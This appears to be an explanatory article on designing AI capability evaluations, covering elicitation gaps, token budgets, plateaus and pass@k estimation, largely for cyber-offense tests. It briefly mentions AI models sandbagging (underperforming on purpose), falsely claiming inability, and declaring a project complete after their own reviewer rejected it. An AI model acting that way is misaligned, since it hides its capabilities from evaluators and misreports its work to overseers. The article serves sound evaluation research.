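# Designing AI capability tests to approach a model's best achievable performance

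## What does a score on a capability test tell us?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as answering biology questions, repairing faulty programs or breaking into computers, and scores the results. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. Some results only help customers compare products, but others help show whether the model could be dangerous, for example by helping somebody attack a power grid, and what safeguards it therefore needs. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) spells out a premise that safety arguments often rest on, which is that if a model does not show a capability under test, it probably cannot cause harm with it. This premise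 relies entirely on failed tests, which are much harder to interpret than passed ones.

Every capability test consists of test items, which are the individual questions or tasks, and a measurement procedure. The procedure is everything else: the prompt, the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts, any help the model gets, and the scoring rule. In a capture-the-flag task, a standard computer security exercise, the item is a deliberately vulnerable program, and the model solves it by exploiting the flaw to recover a secret string. The procedure includes whether the model gets a command line or only a chat window, and how long it may keep trying.

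Official documents differ slightly in how they separate the test items from the way the test is run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines a test item in the same way but counts the choice of items as part of the "evaluation protocol". The draft guidance behind *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, treats choosing a benchmark (a standard set of items) and running it as separate stages.

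### The same items, a different score

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains a suite of capture-the-flag tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. AISI uses a model's successes and failures on these tasks to compute its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Each attempt has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write (a token is a word fragment). AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the horizon for frontier models is roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million on the same tasks. A full working day falls between these estimates, so whether current models appear able to do a day's worth of intrusion work depends on the token budget.

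The absolute numbers are best treated as rough. In an earlier post, AISI gave the length of the suite's longest task as 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond any task the models attempted. AISI also reported in that post that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to 100% on the suite's longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a two-hour frontier at that budget. The comparison between the two budgets is more reliable than either figure because it comes from a single analysis of a single suite.

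### Why a failure proves less than a success

When a model recovers the flag in a capture-the-flag test, its success shows that it can perform at least that well, which sets a lower bound on its capability. This inference can fail if the model guessed, remembered a published solution or found a loophole in the scoring, but an evaluator can look for signs of these in the record of the run.

Failure has no such direct reading, because success takes several things at once. The model needs the ability, and it also needs enough budget, working tools, instructions it can follow, a disposition to attempt the task, and a scorer that recognises a correct answer. A success shows that all of these were in place. A failure shows that at least one was missing, and does not identify which. The ordinary culprits, other than inability, are these:

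- The budget ran out. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare a test with a small budget and a single submission to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.
- A tool was missing or broken, or the prompt gave the wrong syntax for it.
- The model refused. Besides refusals on ethical grounds, METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists mistaken claims of inability (a model with a browser replies that it cannot use the internet) and "laziness", where the model does part of the job and proposes that somebody else finish it.
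- Something in the software went wrong. A bug cuts off the end of the instructions, the scoring program rejects a right answer, a website blocks the model as a bot. The company serving the model may also be running a degraded copy of it without saying so.
- The prompt suited the model badly. As the International Network observes, such a test reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one.
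- The model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

METR proposed sorting failures by how easily an evaluator could remove them. A "spurious" failure has a simple fix that works on practically any task, such as repairing a bug or reminding the model to use its remaining budget. Under METR's proposal, evaluators would fix these failures even in the final test, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and it still counts as a failure if good-faith efforts to fix it on practice tasks don't work. METR placed "tradeoffs" between the two. For example, a model that exhausts its budget by checking every step too carefully would do better on that task if it worked faster, but worse on others. METR called these categories informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using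 them. Even a "real" failure doesn't prove that a model is incapable of a task, since METR's definition includes failures that happen because nobody has yet built the software the model needs.

The share of failures that have nothing to do with ability depends heavily on the kind of test. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks. More than half of the failed attempts ended because time ran out, and the share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the software around the model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models short questions that most people find easy. Of the 5,823 failures, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, 2% were answers cut off by the output limit, and 0.1% were software errors. Readers therefore have more reason to suspect that time limits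 lowered a score on a long, many-step task than on a quiz.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means getting a trained model to perform as well as it can on a task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some techniques: prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. Another is to build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop for working through a task. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or rewards, is also an elicitation technique. According to AISI, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

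A little notation makes the logic exact. Hold the model and the items fixed, and write $s(p)$ for the expected score under procedure $p$. Suppose that some user of the model could adopt any procedure in a set $P$. The best score within that user's reach is

$$S^{*} = \max_{p \in P} s(p)$$

and for every procedure in $P$ that an evaluator tries, $s(p) \le S^{*}$. The elicitation gap is the difference, $S^{*} - s(p)$. An evaluator can shrink it by trying better procedures, but nobody observes $S^{*}$ itself, so nobody observes the gap. What people do observe, sometimes, is that it was at least a certain size, because somebody else came along and did better. (The inequality also fails if the evaluator uses a procedure outside $P$, for instance by giving the model help that no real user would have. Then the score may be too high.)

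The standard example of a test score understating a model's capability, retold by Barnett and Thiergart, comes from 2024. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The first measurement had therefore missed 95 percentage points, and no one could have inferred this from the 5% score alone.

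*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability describes only a testing configuration unless it also states how the testers elicited that capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies the point to developers, whose evaluations measure what the model can do with their own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget. An outsider with more computing power, or just a different hunch about the model's strengths, can exceed the published score.

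A model's maximum performance matters when evaluators are worried about misuse. A hospital choosing software to summarise patient notes cares instead about how the model performs in ordinary use, so its tests need to reproduce that use faithfully.

### The worst case for a given adversary

The best a model could possibly do depends on who is trying, with what resources, and for how long. Evaluators of misuse therefore need "worst-case performance" to mean the most capable performance that a specified threat actor could get from the model with specified resources and time. The threat actor is the person or group whose misuse the test is meant to anticipate. In the notation above, specifying the actor, resources and time fixes the set $P$.

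Actors differ in how skilled they are at elicitation, whether they know the subject well enough to write a good prompt and recognise a good answer, and how much computing power they can pay for. We can learn about several kinds of actor from a single test. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at very high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, while results at low budgets show what people with little money could do. A model that needs 50 million tokens to break into a system and one that needs 500,000 may reach the same top score and still pose quite different risks.

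Defining the worst case by what a particular adversary could achieve also makes the evaluator's job easier than finding an absolute maximum. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the testing team as a stand-in for the adversary. If the team is at least as capable as the people it represents, its best result is an upper bound on theirs. Evaluators can check whether the team is capable enough by comparing the two groups' labour and skill. In the post's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors can stand in for lone-wolf terrorists because the contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists combined and are probably better at the work. The same team could not stand in for the whole open-source community.

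Barnett and Thiergart accept the reasoning in principle but doubt that evaluators currently meet its conditions. They expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but not necessarily nation states, whose abilities are in any case secret. They also note that an evaluator's advantages, such as permission to fine-tune the model, disappear once an attacker steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The two accounts agree more than they seem to, since in both the meaning of a result depends on how testers compare with attackers. Testers can easily outperform some attackers but have no chance of outperforming others.

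The period matters because more procedures become available over time. People publish better scaffolds and training methods, and the price of a token falls, so a token budget that only a government can afford this year may later be affordable for a hobbyist. A correct bound on what an actor can do with a model in the next six months may therefore be wrong in two years, even if the model hasn't changed. Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation at intervals as methods improve. This helps only while the developer still controls the model, because nobody can recall publicly released weights.

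### Unreliability is a different worst case

In everyday engineering, "worst case" usually means the worst performance a user might get, which is close to the opposite of the meaning here. A bridge, for example, has to hold even in the worst conditions it faces. Kelly and colleagues measured language models' worst-case performance in this everyday sense, and their results show how far it can be from the models' best performance.

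Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each family consisting of one question and three close variants. A typical question asks how many of the mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers sampled six answers per question from each model and computed two kinds of score from the same answers. One is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The other, written pass^k, is the probability that all $k$ succeed. For a model that gets a question right half the time, independently on each try, four attempts give

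$$\text{pass@}4 = 1 - 0.5^{4} \approx 94\%, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}4 = 0.5^{4} \approx 6\%.$$

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Each model also made four attempts at every question in a family, giving sixteen answers per family. The five best models got at least one of the sixteen right in every family, and all sixteen right in an average of 85.8% of families. The gap between these two measures is the useful result, and it was much wider for weaker models. GPT-6 Luna, for example, scored 98.5% on the lenient measure and 25.6% on the strict one. These figures do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly.

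A pharmacist who relies on every answer needs the strict measure, but the lenient measure is the relevant one for an attacker who can try sixteen times, see which attempt worked and discard the rest. A model's unreliability is therefore poor protection against misuse when attempts are easy to repeat and success is easy to recognise. It protects better when the attacker gets only one chance or cannot tell a working recipe from a plausible wrong one.

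### Better questions are no substitute for a better procedure

Test items that are harder and closer to the real danger are necessary, but they don't solve the problem of false negatives. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a highly relevant item that simulates a network a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break through. No model AISI tested completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who ran it at 2.5 million tokens would have recorded a failure for every model, including those able to finish with a larger budget. Under a fixed budget, harder items may even produce more false negatives, since longer tasks are more likely to be cut off.

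Better prompting or a larger budget also can't make up for a test that is too easy or measures the wrong skill. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's capture-the-flag suite. A larger budget could not have shown how much further they might go, because the suite had no harder tasks. Similarly, a chemistry quiz with unlimited time and perfect prompting still measures performance on a chemistry quiz, which may have little to do with the ability to make anything in a laboratory.

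Buchanan and colleagues studied both task defects and time limits in Terminal-Bench. They found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. One task's scoring program required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. Repairing the tasks changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points. Terminal-Bench packages each task with its own scoring tests and resource limits, so some of these repairs changed the procedure as well as the item. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one scaffold than with another, and most of that difference disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. Task repairs and extra time addressed different causes of failure, so neither could replace the other; extra time would not have revealed the unstated database rule, for example.

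Once the test items are fixed, an evaluator can narrow the elicitation gap in four ways. They can increase the computing budget for each attempt or allow more attempts. They can give the model help, from a hint to confirmation that an answer is correct. They can also search harder for the prompts, tools, scaffold and further training that bring out its best performance. Attackers can use versions of the same methods, though often to a lesser extent. Used carelessly, these methods can also overstate the model's capability. A generous hint may give away the hard part of the task, and enough guesses at a multiple-choice question will eventually include the right answer.

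## How much does the computing budget of an attempt change the result?

An AI agent works on a long task in a loop. It reads the record so far, writes a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each pass uses tokens, so a larger budget allows more passes and lets the agent finish tasks with more steps. The agent can also use tokens to plan, check an answer before submitting it, and start again when an approach fails. AISI found that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, and help little where feedback is weak or absent.

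A token budget allows less work than its size suggests, because it usually counts what the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent that rereads a 100,000-token transcript at every step uses about a million tokens in ten steps, even if it writes only a line or two each time.

The growing record is also limited by the model's context window, the fixed amount of text it can take in at once. An attempt that fills the window has to stop, even if budget remains. With context compaction, the software replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes, and the attempt continues. McFadyen and colleagues set this to happen whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. Compaction lets an attempt run to tens of millions of tokens, but the agent may lose any detail that the summary leaves out.

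### Did the test stop too early?

A capability curve plots measured performance against the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues drew theirs from completed runs by noting when each run first reached its best score. If run $i$ reached its best score $s_i$ after $\kappa_i$ tokens, then the height of the curve at budget $t$ is

$$y(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

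where $N$ is the number of runs and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For pass-or-fail tasks, this is just the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used $t$ tokens.

If the curve is still climbing when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound. To measure the climb, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the cap (the largest budget they allowed) with the score at half the cap:

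$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

Dividing by $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.301$ converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in budget. They counted a curve as having plateaued if $g_{\text{cap}}$ was below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase. Suppose a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at a cap of 10 million. Then $g_{\text{cap}} = 3/0.301 \approx 10$ points per tenfold increase, so the test stopped too early.

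The threshold allows a rise of only 0.3 points between half the cap and the cap. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, two late successes in the 500 runs are enough to exceed it. With 12 tasks, a single late success in 60 runs gives about 5.5 points per tenfold increase. On a small test, a "still rising" label can therefore depend on one or two lucky runs, and a "plateau" label may mean only that no such run occurred.

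### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues covered six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro tested software work, FrontierMath tested advanced mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam tested expert knowledge across many subjects, and HealthBench tested answers to medical questions. Each model attempted every task five times with automatic feedback on whether a submitted answer was correct, and five times without it. The researchers added AISI's existing data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. Token caps ranged from 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones, with a cap of 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks.

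For the five main benchmarks, the researchers estimated the budget that published evaluations typically allow and measured how much the average score rose between that budget and their own cap. If the typical budget was a range, they started from its upper end. The last column below shows each gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Cap | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
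|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 0.9M–7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5M–16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Extra tokens appear to make little difference on Terminal-Bench because the comparison covers only the range from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. Over that range, scores climbed almost as steeply as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still above the plateau threshold at the cap. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model reached its plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure, 11.7 ± 11.0, is the least certain because it rests on only 12 tasks.

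AISI's blog post on test-time compute reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, which seems to disagree with these results. Part of the difference is that AISI measured from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the typical range for both benchmarks. Starting there is arguably fairer for Terminal-Bench, since the top of the range corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours and the median task allows 15 minutes.

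The units probably differ too. AISI reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of only 12 points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million. Both can be true if AISI's percentages are proportional increases rather than percentage points. The six models solved about two-thirds of the software tasks at the caps, so a 25% proportional increase would mean a rise from roughly 53% to 66%, or 13 points. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all of that rise would come before 7.3 million tokens, where the other comparison begins.

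### Why a fixed cap hits long tasks first

The clearest evidence that large budgets matter comes from computer security. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests AISI ran alongside Irregular, a company that also evaluates models' hacking abilities. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models released from November 2025 onwards gained more than older ones. The samples were large enough to establish the trend but too small to determine exact success rates.

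The effect is at least as strong on whole networks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack against a corporate network and a 7-step attack against an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement. The best run completed 22 of the 32 corporate steps, equivalent to about 6 of the estimated 14 hours an expert would need for the whole attack. AISI later estimated about 20 hours for the same network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and that performance would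 probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

Scores rise smoothly with the computing budget, even though each run either succeeds or fails. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, traced this pattern to individual tasks. The number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies within a fairly narrow range, so its chance of success stays low until the budget approaches that range and then climbs steeply. Different tasks need very different numbers of tokens, so each increase in budget makes success likely on another group of tasks, and the average score across many tasks rises steadily.

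The tasks that need the most tokens are mostly those that take people longest. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens that any model had needed to succeed, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own security tasks. The relationship approximately follows a power law,

$$n \approx c\,h^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0,$$

where $h$ is the human time, $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. With an exponent of 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are very round numbers, since an exponent of 1 would make an hour's task only 60 times as expensive as a minute's, and not a thousand times.

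A cap of $B$ tokens therefore excludes tasks longer than about $(B/c)^{1/a}$, while shorter tasks still get a full attempt. If tokens were the only obstacle, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million would make the longest feasible task between 20 and 70 times longer. AISI measured a much smaller increase. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a factor of six, and the horizon at the frontier rose about sevenfold. So the models could do a good deal more than they showed under the lower cap, but they also failed longer tasks for reasons other than the cap.

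The time a task takes a human is a poor guide to the budget for any single task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings with agents' token use on 500 software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.32 (where 1 would be perfect agreement), and 11% of the repairs rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average repair rated at under 15 minutes. These findings are compatible with AISI's, because the repairs cover a much narrower range of lengths than AISI's tasks, and because the paper counted all the tokens an agent used, while AISI counted only those in the successful attempt that used the fewest. An evaluator can use the power law to choose a budget for a whole suite, while leaving plenty of room for tasks that don't fit it.

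Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of the gain from a larger budget arises because larger tasks take more work, for people and for models, rather than because spending more on the same task gives a better answer. Over a wide range of task sizes, the model's cost stays a roughly constant fraction of the human's. On this view, a fixed cap gives larger tasks too little budget. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that would each take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run.

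### Newer models lose the most

An old model that gets stuck after a million tokens scores about the same with or without a cap at 2.5 million, but a newer model that could have kept working productively loses credit for any tasks it would have solved beyond the cap. On the capture-the-flag tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' scores rose more steeply with budget, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and steepness. The correlation was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

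The evidence on steepness is mixed beyond these benchmarks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found no consistent trend over time in the rate of gain per token, although the largest useful budget did grow. That growth is enough to make a fixed cap understate what newer models can do. The effect is partly offset because newer models need fewer tokens for many tasks that older ones could already do. Later models used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks for which McFadyen and colleagues tested this.

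A fixed token cap can make progress look slower. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon on its security tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months, measured at 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released in the year before its July analysis, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months.

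The 60% figure is uncertain because it relies on the same extrapolation as the 14-hour horizon, and only six of the suite's tasks take eight hours or more. AISI keeps the cap low so that success rates stay low enough to calculate a horizon and compare models over time. In May it reported that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate horizons, but it later estimated the uncapped horizons with a statistical fit. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its exact size depends on that fit.

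### When the curve goes flat

A plateau is much better evidence of a limit than a single low score, but the limit may not be the model's. The plateau formula also gives the same result for a model that has reached its ceiling and one that hasn't yet begun to succeed. If an evaluator gave credit on The Last Ones only for completing the whole attack and stopped at 10 million tokens, every model would score zero at both 5 million and 10 million. This would count as a plateau, although some models could finish with a larger budget. *EdgeBench* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves, which are flat at both ends, to agents' performance against time spent working in an environment, plotted on a logarithmic scale. Partial credit helps evaluators distinguish the two ends. McFadyen and colleagues scored The Last Ones by steps completed and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off low and Mythos Preview high,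 while the other three models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

A curve also goes flat if agents stop using their tokens. To avoid paying for endless repetition, McFadyen and colleagues had a second model end any run in which the agent kept submitting equivalent answers. On HealthBench, this ended at least 99.5% of runs before they exhausted their budget. The flat line out to 10 million tokens therefore shows that the agents ran out of new answers early, not what they would have achieved with 10 million tokens of actual work. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the runs without feedback used the full budget.

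Agents also give up early on open-ended work. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both runs used less than half of the money budgeted for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The organisers of another benchmark, PostTrainBench, manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Such a prompt is an easy way to check whether a plateau comes from the model's ability or from its tendency to stop early.

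Time limits can flatten a curve for reasons that have even less to do with ability. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave models three hours on each of 77 tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 36, including 34 within the first hour, so a one-hour limit would hardly have affected its score. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median solution took 141 minutes, and a one-hour limit would have dropped it from eighth place to 13th. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 would have fallen from fourth to ninth. It typically needed fewer steps per solved task than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its steps were slow, and it completed fewer than 80 in three hours. An attacker who had faster hardware or was willing to wait longer wouldn't face the same limit.

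The scaffold is harder to rule out. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems where a solution can always be improved. They rated the best solution found at each budget on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Their baseline was to make repeated independent attempts and keep the best. Each of eleven such attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best of ten beats an eleventh with ten-to-one odds. The baseline therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

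The agents improved faster than this reference at first, but after the first few compactions they improved no faster and often more slowly. The problems still had room for improvement, since the strongest human contestants kept getting better for days in programming contests of the same kind. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens among three sessions and scored 264 points higher than with one long session. The model and the total budget were the same, so at least part of the slowdown came from the way the agent used a long session.

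Evaluators can test a plateau by changing the scaffold and the budget and checking whether the result changes. METR (2026) compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own coding agents, and found no significant difference in the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code still seemed to be rising at its cap of 8 million tokens, so METR reran the test with 32 million. The estimated horizon barely changed. If a plateau remains after both changes, it is much more likely to reflect the model's own limit, at least for that model and that kind of task.

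METR's second run also shows that a rising curve can mislead. An agent that knows its budget may pace itself, or hurry to submit just before its tokens run out, so successes can cluster near the cap wherever the evaluator sets it. In a later review of capability metrics, METR (2026) distinguishes a curve read off a single long run from one built from separate runs at each budget. The two agree only if agents behave the same way whatever budget they expect. Otherwise, the curve from a long run understates what an agent could do on a small budget and overstates the gain from extra tokens. METR doesn't know how large this effect is, but repeating a sample of tasks at a low cap would measure it with little compute.

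### Cost and the minimum informative budget

A single large run is often affordable. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average security run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500 per model, and varying the scaffold or anything else would add to that. Runs in many public tests cost far less. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 runs for one set of agent leaderboards cost $40,000, or less than $2 each.

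In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, models must rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. A single run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt on its leaderboard but limits each attempt to seven days, so a run at that pace would reach the time limit well before finishing.

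AISI's March post suggests that evaluators can economise by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It starts high because small budgets produce few successes, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again as runs that won't succeed continue. The budget where it is lowest is the most economical for getting successes, but it is too small for a worst-case test, since an attacker who needs only one success on a hard target may be willing to pay well above that minimum.

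Another option is to run fewer repeats while keeping each run the same length. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks such as mathematics and science questions, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. The tool requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what a dangerous-capability test is meant to find.

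Forecasting from short runs would save the most computation. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive model generations using only 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, whereas their full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens. Finding a model's limits is harder than ranking models. The researchers also found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve, and those tasks matter most for judging whether a model has become dangerous.

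AISI is therefore trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the smallest budget at which a failure is evidence about the model. It checks whether more compute still lets the model solve harder tasks. No single budget is right for all tests. On the evidence so far, 16,000 tokens were enough for HealthBench under one scaffold, while 50 million were too few for AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, where all ten models were still improving at the cap. Evaluators would also have to recheck the minimum for each new generation of models, because the useful budget keeps growing.

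An evaluator who knows the threat actor's resources may not need to reach the plateau. But the actor could spend $1,000 on many shorter attempts instead of one long one.

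## What can repeated attempts show?

AISI's security runs cost about $10 on average, so an actor with $1,000 could make about a hundred attempts at one target. Language models choose each token partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can take different routes, and one may succeed where the other fails. An evaluator who runs each task once sees only one of those routes.

If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success, pass@k, is therefore

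$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For a whole test, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the tasks. If $p$ is 0.5 on half of the tasks and 0.01 on the other half, a single attempt succeeds 25.5% of the time. Ten attempts solve nearly all of the easy tasks but only 9.6% of the hard ones, so pass@10 is about 55%. A hundred attempts solve 63% of the hard tasks, which raises pass@100 to about 82%.

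Averaging across tasks must come last because pass@10 depends on how $p$ varies between tasks. If $p$ were 0.255 on every task, pass@1 would still be 25.5%, but pass@10 would be 95%. Two models can therefore have the same pass@1 and differ by 40 points on pass@10.

A model that scores zero on the first attempt can still have some ability. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports that R1-7B, a small reasoning model, had a pass@1 of 0 and a pass@32 of 26% when multiplying four-digit numbers in base 7. A success rate of just under 1% per attempt would produce that result if all the problems were equally hard. In other conditions, the gains levelled off after 8 to 16 attempts.

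### Estimating pass@k

The evaluator never sees $p$, only that $c$ of $n$ attempts succeeded. Putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives an answer that is too low on average, because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises, so an unlucky sample lowers the estimate more than a lucky one raises it. The standard estimator, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to the paper on OpenAI's Codex programming model, avoids this bias:

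$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad k \le n.$$

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains the formula as an average over every possible group of $k$ attempts from the $n$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such groups, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. If one of ten attempts succeeded, the estimate of pass@5 is $1 - 126/252 = 50\%$, because half of the groups of five include the one success. Using $p = 0.1$ directly would give 41%.

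When $k$ equals $n$ there is only one group, so the estimate for each task is either 0 or 1 and the result is noisy. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making two to four times as many attempts as the $k$ of interest. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) found that the noise can disrupt rankings of models. It ranked 11 models on four mathematics contests, with up to 80 attempts per question. On two contests, rankings by pass@k often failed to settle. On the other two, they took about 70 and 49 attempts on average to settle, against 44 and 27 for rankings by estimated single-attempt success. The paper recommends replacing pass@k with the estimated single-attempt success rate, reported with its uncertainty. This is sensible for choosing between products, but the single-attempt rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

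More attempts also don't make up for having few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 results as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate, but the correct figure for a wider population of tasks was 7.3 points. With extra attempts, an evaluator learns more about the tasks in the test but nothing about the dangerous tasks it left out.

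Comparing pass@k at small and large $k$ can show where an improvement came from. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on about 500 simulated business tasks before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. With 20 attempts, the two versions performed almost equally well. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve with enough tries. Other training might do more, since pass@k measures only the current model, not what further training could add.

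### What zero successes leave open

A model may fail every attempt at the hardest tasks in a dangerous-capability test. The estimator then gives a pass@k of zero for every $k$. The usual estimate of its standard error is also zero, so a table of results may show 0% ± 0%. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, this doesn't establish that the true probability of success is zero.

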